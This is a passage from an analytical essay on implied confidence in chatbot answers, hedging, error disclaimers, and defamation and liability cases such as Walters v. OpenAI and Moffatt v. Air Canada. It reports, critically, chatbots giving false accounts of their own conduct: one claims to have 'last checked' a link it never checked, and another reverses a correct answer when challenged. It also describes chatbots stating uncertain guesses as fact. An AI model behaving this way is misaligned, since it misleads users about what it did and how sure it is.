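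The researchers could show readers the speaker's habit through ten earlier answers, marked to show which ones the speaker had been sure of. They could get this information by asking the clerk in private and, for the chatbot, from model confidence. Each speaker would have been unsure of three of the ten answers. A speaker who hedges would have put "probably" in those three, and one who doesn't would have left it out of all ten.

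The records would also have to contain the same number of mistakes, since Colombatto and Fleming found that past accuracy alone changes how confident a speaker seems. Zhou and colleagues' later games give another reason for care, because confident mistakes seemed to do more lasting damage than needless hedges. In one game, Marvin claimed to be certain of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, but players chose correctly in only 86% of them, compared with 98% for players whose Marvin had instead hedged five right answers at the start.

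Each reader would then say how confident the speaker was and how likely the ferry is to leave at 21:40. The explanations predict different patterns in the answers about the speaker's confidence.

| If the confidence comes from | Chatbot compared with clerk | Hedges when unsure compared with never hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about machines | Chatbot seems surer | No difference |
| Reasoning about the missing hedge | No difference when both have the same known habit | The one who hedges seems surer |
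| A default signal of knowledge | No difference | Little difference in what the sentence conveys, though readers may trust the one who never hedges less |

A reader who follows the formula exactly would be certain that the speaker who hedges whenever unsure is sure of 21:40, and would put the chance at 70% for the speaker who never hedges. Real readers' ratings of the two speakers would presumably be closer. The results could also be mixed, with readers rating the chatbot a few points above the clerk throughout and the hedging habit affecting ratings of both. The habit might matter less for the chatbot, since people reasoned less about the words ChatGPT could have used than about those an adult could have used.

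The groups that know nothing about the speaker's habits most resemble the ferry visitor. If their ratings for the chatbot are close to those of the group that knows it hedges when unsure, they are assuming it has that habit without having seen it. Ratings close to those of the group that knows it never hedges would mean that they infer nothing from the missing hedge.

Researchers could tell another group that the chatbot had no choice of wording, because it could only select a time from a menu and a program put that time into a fixed sentence. Any confidence this group still inferred from "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" couldn't come from reasoning about why the chatbot had left out "probably". Researchers could then repeat the test with a question that people don't expect computers to be good at, such as whether the ticket inspector in a photograph looks annoyed. If faith in machines explains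 the chatbot's advantage over the clerk, most of that advantage should disappear.

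## Does a general warning about mistakes cancel the implied confidence?

Chatbot pages usually carry a standing notice about errors. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, quotes OpenAI's as it read in January 2026: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Suppose the ferry visitor sees a line like this whenever he opens the chatbot, and then reads, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40." A harbour clerk who added "but I'm not sure" to that sentence would cancel, or withdraw, the confidence it implies without contradicting herself. It is less clear that a notice at the edge of a screen does the same.

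### Cancelling one claim or all of them

The clerk's "but I'm not sure" is a local cancellation, because it applies to a single claim. A sign on her window reading "Our staff sometimes give wrong times" would be an attempt at standing cancellation, covering everything she says. A change of activity can also remove the implied confidence. In a quiz, a contestant can guess "1760" without implying confidence, even with no hedge or sign.

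To see how the sign differs from the hedge, let the clerk go on to insist that she is sure:

- "It leaves at 21:40, but I'm not sure. I'm sure of it."
- "I sometimes get times wrong. It leaves at 21:40. I'm sure of it."

Only the first speech contradicts itself. The speaker can admit to occasional mistakes and still be sure about this ferry. Similarly, a guidebook writer who is 99% sure of each of the book's 200 facts should expect about two of them to be wrong. She can say so in the preface and still state every departure time without a hedge.

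So the visitor can believe the notice and still take the chatbot to be sure of 21:40. He also can't tell from the notice how often to expect mistakes, because "can make mistakes" is true both of a system that is wrong once in ten thousand answers and of one that is wrong half the time.

### What the notice does to a summer of ferry times

Suppose a chatbot gives the visitor 100 departure times over a summer and 80 of them are right. At first he thinks each one is 95% likely to be right. The notice appears with all 100, so it can't be evidence about any one of them, but it may lower his opinion of the chatbot as a whole. If it lowers his confidence in each time to 80%, he is well calibrated but still can't tell which 20 are wrong.

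A second chatbot is also right 80 times out of 100. It has no notice, but it puts "probably" in 25 of its answers, and only 10 of those are right. Of its 75 unhedged answers, 70 are right. The table assumes the visitor has learned these rates and has the patience to check 25 of the 100 answers.

| | How likely he should think an answer is to be right | Wrong times he finds in 25 checks |
|---|---|---|
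| Standing notice | 80% for every answer | 5 on average |
| Local hedges | 40% with "probably", 93% without | 15 |

His average trust is the same in both rows. He can use the hedges to decide where to make his 25 checks, but with the notice he can only pick at random.

If he had other reasons to trust some answers more than others, the notice wouldn't change which ones he trusted more. Suppose he was 95% confident in the answer about the big mainland ferry and 60% confident in the one about the little island boat, and the notice halves the odds he would give on each. His confidence falls to about 90% for the ferry and about 43% for the island boat. The percentages fall by different amounts only because he already had reasons to trust one answer more than the other.

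A general drop in trust can still be useful. If a wrong time would leave the visitor stranded on the quay overnight, he may not bother to check answers he is 95% confident in, but decide to check them all if his confidence falls to 80%. However, if he is going to check every answer against the timetable, it might be more sensible to start there.

### What has a reader accepted?

Someone could reply that a visitor who has accepted the notice has no ground for inferring confidence, because he knows that some of the chatbot's statements are wrong and has agreed to check the ones that matter. Grice's account seems to support this. The inference from Quality assumes that the speaker has adequate evidence, and the notice could remove that assumption, much as face-down cards remove the assumption that a player knows all six. The notice might also count as the hedge. A speaker who had already warned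 the visitor would not need to add "probably" to each statement, so leaving it out of the ferry answer would imply nothing.

I find this persuasive only with an extra premise, that the chatbot's mistakes come without hedges.

 

Someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong a fifth of the time may also think that, like the clerk, it says "probably" when it is in danger of being wrong. OpenAI's notice gives him no reason to drop that second belief, because it concerns the chatbot's accuracy and not its wording. A notice that read "This system states its guesses in the same words as its facts" would give him a reason. If he believed it, he could infer nothing from a missing "probably" and would have to rely on the chatbot's overall record. That notice would be a standing cancellation of the implied confidence, though it still wouldn't show him which answers to check.

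The notice also doesn't turn the exchange into a quiz, where guesses are acceptable. If the visitor had typed "Take a guess: when does the last ferry leave?", he would have changed the activity himself. But he asked because he wanted to catch a boat, and a sign at the harbour office warning that times may be wrong wouldn't change that. Advertising works against the notice too. The law firm Quinn Emanuel remarks in *Defamation in the AI Era* that companies increasingly market these tools as powerful and accurate research assistants.

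### Do disclaimers change what readers think?

Greussing and colleagues tested a standing disclaimer in Germany in October 2023. They asked 508 people to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and introduced the participants to a chatbot called ChatAI. A randomly chosen group also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor. Everyone then read the same conversation, in which ChatAI explained what the particles do and whether they carry health risks. They rated how trustworthy and objective the chatbot was and how credible they found its information.

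The disclaimer made no significant difference to trustworthiness or credibility. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any effect smaller than 0.15 on a standard scale called Cohen's f, and these effects were 0.07 and 0.06. The effect on objectivity was statistically significant but, at 0.10, also below the threshold. People's existing opinions of chatbots mattered far more, with an effect of 0.55 on trustworthiness.

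Many participants may have missed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the data sources. Excluding those participants didn't produce a significant effect either, but the remaining sample of about 230 people was too small to rule out a modest one. Greussing and her co-authors also suspect that the warning was too generic, and cite work by Clayton and others in which specific warnings did better than general ones.

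Or participants may have learned nothing new from the disclaimer, since most were already negative or undecided about chatbots. In a second experiment with 1,059 people, the researchers attributed the same sunscreen advice either to ChatAI or to a human scientist. Readers rated the scientist as more trustworthy, by 5.64 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. Readers who already trust a chatbot less have less reason to lower their trust further when they see a disclaimer.

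The earlier results that Greussing and colleagues review are mixed. In 2019, Spence and others found that people who had been made suspicious of a news-delivering robot's accuracy rated it as less credible and were less inclined to act on what they heard. In a 2025 study, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle found that disclaimers had no consistent effect on how people judged AI-written texts.

These findings don't settle what the visitor would do. The experiment measured opinions rather than reliance, and because all of the sunscreen advice was correct, it couldn't show whether a disclaimer helps people catch errors. Still, the result contrasts with the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which adding "I'm not sure, but" to an answer made people less likely to agree with it.

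### Walters v. OpenAI

Courts have faced a similar question in defamation cases. In Georgia, a statement can defame someone only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about that person. A company that warns users about its chatbot's mistakes can therefore argue that readers could not reasonably understand the chatbot's statements that way. A Georgia court accepted this argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025.

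The case began two years earlier with Frederick Riehl, the editor-in-chief of AmmoLand.com, who was researching a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) and AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describe the exchange:

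1. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.
2. He gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents.
3. He tried the link again. After further attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation as its treasurer. The complaint contained no such accusation.
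4. He asked for news reports about the case. ChatGPT answered that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, before the foundation had sued.
5. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl had established that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI, which relied in its motion on "the prominent warnings and disclaimers laced throughout the ChatGPT site", as quoted by AEI. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters replied that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …"

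Judge Tracie Cason sided with OpenAI. The judge reasoned that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's output as stating facts about Walters without trying to verify it, because he had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses" (order quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. OpenAI would have won on either of those grounds alone.

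The judge relied on more than the standing notices. ChatGPT had also said that it couldn't open the link to the complaint, which was a local warning because it concerned the document that ChatGPT went on to summarise. Riehl also had a copy of the complaint and could check the summary against it. The ferry visitor has no warning that the chatbot can't see the timetable, and no copy of the timetable to check its answer against.

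The reasoning also conflates whether a sentence presents something as fact with whether the reader believes it. In the ferry example, a visitor who knows that the clerk is careless may doubt her "21:40" and check the board. He still took her to be telling him when the ferry leaves, or he would have had nothing to check. AEI compares this kind of case to a parody, the mock advertisement in *Hustler* magazine over which the Reverend Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim. He lost because no reasonable reader would have taken it as factual, and readers could see that without looking anything up. The advertisement was a parody rather than a factual report, whereas Riehl had asked for a summary of a real document.

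Timing also matters. Quinn Emanuel notes that the legal standard gives the reasonable reader "time for reflection", so the judge could count the remark about September 2021 even though it came after the accusation. But readers form an impression of confidence as soon as they read the answer. A visitor who reads 21:40 and orders dessert may never reflect on the answer.

### Rulings and arguments on the other side

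Goldman observes that if warnings like these are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits over chatbot falsehoods have no chance of succeeding. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that they can't be enough. A newspaper that calls a named man a child molester can't protect itself by adding that the report might be inaccurate, and a general warning on its front page would protect it even less. By this reasoning, even a local hedge is not a defence. The word "probably" helps the visitor decide whether to check a ferry time, but it does little to protect a man's reputation when his neighbours now think he is probably a criminal.

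A German court has since ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the summaries falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries as Google's own content because the linked sources didn't contain the claims.

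Google had argued that users should verify what the AI writes. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, a company's summary of the case, the court rejected this argument and compared AI summaries to newspaper headlines. Under German press law, a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a statement by itself, even if the article underneath corrects it. The same advisory cites a 2025 Pew study in which users clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

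The two courts considered different readers. The Georgia judge asked about one experienced user, Riehl, who had the real document and soon realized the answer was false. The Munich court had to consider anyone who might search for the publishers, including people who would read only the summary. The ferry visitor is much more like those people than like Riehl.

American courts may yet consider how ordinary readers understand such warnings. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over chatbot output that accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Quinn Emanuel reports that Google sought dismissal partly because its tools had warned users about inaccuracies, and that Starbuck's complaint describes a mothers' group that relied on the output. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative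 Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) explains that the case depends on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage, and that the harder questions about AI are still to come.

Google has also relied on disclaimers in Illinois, where it argued in a brief to a federal judge that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users wouldn't believe that AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's *Google*, 2026). That claim is much broader than the one that succeeded in Georgia, which concerned a journalist who had the complaint in front of him. It may also become harder to defend. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects that growing trust in AI will lead more people to take its answers as accurate without checking, despite any disclaimers.

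A Minnesota case offers some evidence about ordinary readers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that an AI Overview contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes published by 報新聞, had found no ruling on whether this was defamation as of mid-November 2026. But according to the company, customers cancelled their contracts after the summary appeared, which they probably would not have done if they had taken it for a guess.

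## What follows when the system lacks the confidence its wording conveys?

Suppose the visitor's chatbot would give 21:40 in only 58 of 100 runs but states that time without a hedge. He orders dessert and texts two friends to be at the quay by half past nine. He may have neither a good reason to believe the time nor someone to complain to if it is wrong, whereas he would have had both if the harbour clerk had told him.

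### Why a listener may believe a speaker

According to van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, social norms keep what people say reliable. Speakers benefit whenever others believe them, but listeners benefit only if what they hear is usually true, and they would stop listening if it weren't. Some animal signals are reliable without norms. A red deer stag's roar signals his dominance, for example, and its loudness depends on his size. But people can say "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" whether or not they know when it leaves, so human speech needs norms to keep it reliable.

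Van Elswyk proposes a positional norm, under which speakers should use a declarative sentence only if they are in the epistemic position it signals. As long as speakers mostly follow this norm, listeners have warrant for believing them, meaning support that makes the listeners' beliefs likely to be true. Listeners can lose this warrant if they have reason to doubt the speaker, and it never supports a stronger position than the speaker signalled.

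| What the clerk says | What the norm requires of her | What the visitor has warrant for |
|---|---|---|
| "It leaves at 21:40." | She knows it | Believing it, and presuming that he now knows it |
| "It leaves at 21:40, I think." | She thinks so | Thinking so |
| "It probably leaves at 21:40." | It is probable on her evidence | A credence above 50% |
| "It's possible that it leaves at 21:40." | It is possible on her evidence | Treating 21:40 as a possibility |

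Without hedges, a clerk who wasn't sure would have to keep quiet or signal knowledge that she lacked. Van Elswyk argues that hedges exist because they let speakers avoid this choice. By hedging, the clerk can give the visitor the information she has and warn how risky it is to rely on it.

A hedge also reduces what she has to answer for. On this account, she is responsible for being in the position she signalled, not for what the ferry does. If she said "probably", the visitor can ask why she thinks it probable, but not how she knows. He can also refer his friends' questions to her, but she has to answer only for as much as she told him. If he leaves out "probably" when he texts them, he has to answer for the added confidence himself.

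### If nobody enforces the norm

Van Elswyk describes several ways communities get people to follow such norms. People come to value compliance for its own sake, they criticise those who break the norm, and they remember who is unreliable. The clerk probably feels uncomfortable presenting a guess as fact, and she knows that stranded passengers will come back to her window.

None of this clearly applies to a chatbot. It may have no interests for criticism to harm, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, and its reputation matters mainly to the company behind it. Complaints to the company are a poor substitute, because people complain about wrong answers, not overconfident wording. If the ferry does leave at 21:40, nobody complains that the chatbot left out "probably", although its confidence was just as low as if the time had been wrong.

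What the visitor loses depends on how the norm provides warrant. In van Elswyk's version, the norm provides it by making speakers reliable, whether or not the listener thinks about the norm. If no such norm governs chatbots, the visitor lacks this warrant, even if the words on his screen are exactly what the clerk would have texted him. Van Elswyk mentions another version, in which warrant comes from the listener's awareness of the norm. In that version, a visitor who reasonably believed the norm applied to chatbots would have warrant until he learned otherwise.

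On either version, he can still rely on the chatbot's record, as he would on a thermometer's. But a record of being right 80% of the time gives him much weaker support than the knowledge an unhedged statement signals, and he has to find out the record for himself.

The stag shows that a signal can be reliable without a norm. If a chatbot's wording always matched its model confidence, nobody would need to criticise it for overstating. At present, it can produce the same sentence whether 58 or 97 of 100 runs agree, so it has neither the stag's safeguard nor the clerk's.

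### The argument that nobody is responsible

When the friends miss the boat, they may want to know whose fault it was. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr argues that there may be no good answer. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible, but no suitable candidate exists. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with examples such as a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted this.

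Critics call such cases accidents, for which we shouldn't expect anyone to take the blame. Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech, because treating a sentence as a statement already means treating someone as answerable for it. The responsibility is also owed to a particular person. If the clerk tells the visitor the wrong time, she owes him an apology or an excuse, whereas a drunk driver has to answer to society as well as to the victim.

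Löhr imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which Amazon sells with a warning that it needs about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing broken and explain that the assistant is still learning. Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible if the assistant is defective or makes racist remarks, or if the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks. But if it says the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks blaming the company would be inappropriate. That leaves two options, extending the concept of responsibility to some chatbots or concluding that they don't really speak, and Löhr prefers the first.

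The example relies heavily on the assistant continuing to learn after the sale. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers decides when to replace the model, what instructions to give it and whether to connect it to a timetable. HERA summarises a 2026 paper by Voinea and others, who argue that companies can be responsible for harm involving chatbots because they keep meaningful control after release.

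The company could also be responsible, more generally, for releasing a chatbot that states uncertain timetables without a hedge. It couldn't have predicted that the chatbot would say 21:40 for this ferry, but it can test how often the chatbot leaves out hedges. The visitor can then complain to the company about the missing "probably", though still nobody can tell him why the chatbot said 21:40.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

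In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal readily held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". In fact, Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page on its website that gave the correct policy.

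Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund within days, but Air Canada refused it. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

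To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

The airline lost on all five. It argued that the correct information was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare.

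Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything or had any confidence in its answer. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Business Law Today points out that the decision also doesn't carry the authority of a court's ruling.

Löhr could accept the outcome, since a promised refund that doesn't arrive is much like chocolate that turns out to be socks. But the case counts against one part of the argument, because Löhr associates companies with an impersonal kind of responsibility, while Air Canada breached a duty of care to Moffatt in particular.

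The Air Canada ruling is less helpful to someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot. Air Canada was a seller describing its own refund policy, and it had the right answer elsewhere on its site. A ferry operator whose chatbot gave the wrong departure time would be in much the same position. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot doesn't run the ferry and may never have had the timetable. A visitor who got the wrong time from that chatbot would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care and that he was reasonable to rely on the answer. The *Walters* ruling suggests that warnings and the user's own experience could count against him.

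### Complaining to the chatbot

Users often complain to the chatbot itself. In a master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) looked for such complaints in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Erdal excluded conversations that were short, contained code or were not in English, then searched the remaining 97,729 for users' objections and for repeated apologies from the chatbot. The search found 24 conversations in which a user pursued an error over several turns, and Erdal analysed six of them closely.

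Some users corrected the chatbot, as people correct each other. When it said the asteroid Perdix was number 11195, one user asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Others tested it by asking for something they already knew, such as the words of a hymn. Some suggested their own explanations for its mistakes, and some complained.

The chatbot usually responded in kind. It apologised for getting the asteroid's number wrong but didn't explain why, so the user asked whether it had hallucinated. It denied this, and the two argued about the word for several turns. In another conversation, a user asked for a link to a laptop maker's support page and received three dead links. The user complained, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The chatbot replied that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked any link.

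Erdal calls this performative accountability. The chatbot produces what looks like an explanation because the user has treated it as someone who owes one. When the visitor asks the clerk how she knows the time, she tells him what she based her statement on, but the chatbot's answer may be another plausible sentence unconnected to how it arrived at 21:40.

Asking "Are you sure?" may not help either. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot said that 9791 wasn't a prime number. Asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said, correctly, that 9791 was prime. Asked again, it went back to its first answer. Someone who asked this question to find out whether the first answer needed a "probably" would learn only that the chatbot changes its answer when challenged.

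One user didn't want an explanation for the chatbot's errors and treated them as faults to work around. The user asked for a paragraph about a Canadian legal case on a patient's right to refuse treatment, and the chatbot kept inventing the facts. After two short corrections, the user pasted in 175 words of accurate background, eventually got a usable paragraph and thanked the chatbot.

These conversations can't show how common any of this is, because Erdal looked for users who had noticed an error and kept objecting. The models are also old, and Erdal expects fewer dead links from newer ones that can search the web. The users also had an advantage over the ferry visitor, because they already knew the right answer or could click on the link. He may discover the mistake only when he reaches an empty quay.

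### Comparing the remedies

Since complaints come too late, it would be better if readers could tell from the wording which answers to doubt. A remedy should therefore make unhedged answers noticeably more reliable than hedged ones. The table compares several remedies, assuming, as before, that the chatbot is sure of 700 answers in every 1,000.

| Policy | Hedges when unsure | Hedges when sure | Chance of being sure, given no hedge | Chance of being sure, given a hedge |
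|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15% | 5% | 72% | 44% |
| Hedge mainly when unsure | 80% | 10% | 91% | 23% |
| Hedge much more often in general | 80% | 60% | 82% | 64% |
| Hedge everything | 100% | 100% | No such answers | 70% |

Hedging mainly when unsure works best and would make the chatbot as informative as the clerk. The chatbot might not lose its users' trust, either. Van Elswyk cites a 2007 study by Tenney and others in which people found inaccurate speakers more believable if they had expressed hesitation than if they had sounded confident.

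Hedging everything fails because a hedge is equally likely whether the chatbot is sure or not, so Bayes' rule leaves the visitor at the 70% he started with. It also deprives him of the 700 answers he could have relied on. Van Elswyk makes a similar point about people who hedge to be polite or to avoid blame. They lose little, since nobody can easily prove they were surer than they sounded, but their listeners get warrant only for the weaker claim.

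A chatbot that hedges more often in general does a little better, because its wording still varies with its confidence. But it hedges 660 answers, and its confidence is high for nearly two thirds of them, so a visitor who checked every hedged answer would waste most of his effort.

Alternatively, developers could leave the wording alone and teach readers that a missing hedge means almost nothing, but this wouldn't show them which statements to check. Erdal reports that Pütz and Esposito want users to learn a new communicative competence that includes constant suspicion of the output. Suspicion has the same limitation unless something in the answer indicates which statements to doubt.

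Under a more useful convention, the reverse of the usual one, the chatbot would add "I'm certain" to answers it was sure of, and readers would treat everything else as a guess. If it did this for 90% of the answers it was sure of and 20% of the rest, there would be a 91% chance that it was sure of an answer marked "certain", the same as for the clerk's unhedged answers. But readers would have to unlearn the habit of relying on unhedged answers. In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, players relied on these almost as often as on answers that claimed certainty. The visitor would also have to remember to treat "It leaves at 21:40" as a guess when he reads it on his phone, even though he could take the same words as a report at the harbour office.

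People can sometimes adjust to a speaker who hedges in an unusual way. Van Elswyk describes someone who says "probably" when she knows something and uses weaker words when she thinks it is only probable. A listener familiar with this habit can conclude from her "probably" that she knows. This works because the speaker still uses different words for different levels of confidence.

### What developers ask of their models

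Two of the largest developers have published rules that favour expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours for the first version in 2024. The February 2025 version kept the instruction as a guideline, according to the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Context can override guidelines more easily than any other instructions in the Spec, and "Do not lie" ranks above them.

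Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. Mowshowitz lists "calibrated" among the honesty properties in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. One reason the constitution gives for honesty is that people must be able to trust what AIs say "both about themselves and about the world". An unhedged ferry time conveys both kinds of information, because it states when the ferry leaves and suggests how sure the system is.

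A chatbot could follow the instruction "Express uncertainty" literally by hedging everything. Van Elswyk's positional norm also permits hedging what one knows, because someone who knows when the ferry leaves also thinks so, and may therefore say "I think". A calibrated speaker can't hedge an answer she is sure of, because that misstates her confidence just as much as leaving out a hedge when she is unsure. Only a requirement of calibration, then, would give readers the contrast they need between hedged and unhedged answers.

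However, a written rule doesn't tell the visitor how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". To judge how much confidence to infer from a missing hedge, he would need measurements of how often the model hedges on questions like his. A developer that published them would tell him more than the rule does.

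### When a guess needs no hedge

Someone could object that often nothing needs remedying. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, speakers may properly state a best guess without a hedge, at least in relaxed conversation. On their view, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" could be a good answer even if the chatbot gave that time a probability of only 45%, as long as no other time was more likely.

A chatbot can reasonably leave a guess unhedged when the user can see that it is a guess and a mistake would do little harm. A user who asks who will win Saturday's match knows that the chatbot can't know, so "probably" would add nothing. Hedging is also unnecessary when a user says that he is sketching an itinerary and will confirm the times later.

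An unhedged guess about the last ferry won't do for a visitor who is about to order dessert. Mandelkern and Dorst themselves expect an unsure speaker to hedge when the listener urgently needs the answer. A clerk can apply this rule because she can see the visitor's suitcase and the clock. A chatbot may have only the words "When does the last ferry leave?", which could come from someone planning a trip at home or someone in a restaurant at nine in the evening. Unless the conversation shows which, the chatbot can't assume that a guess is good enough.

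The reply also limits what a developer who relies on it can expect of readers. If the norm requires only a best guess, then, by van Elswyk's reasoning, the reader is justified only in treating the answer as a best guess. The developer can't defend 21:40 as a permissible guess and also expect the visitor to plan his evening around it.
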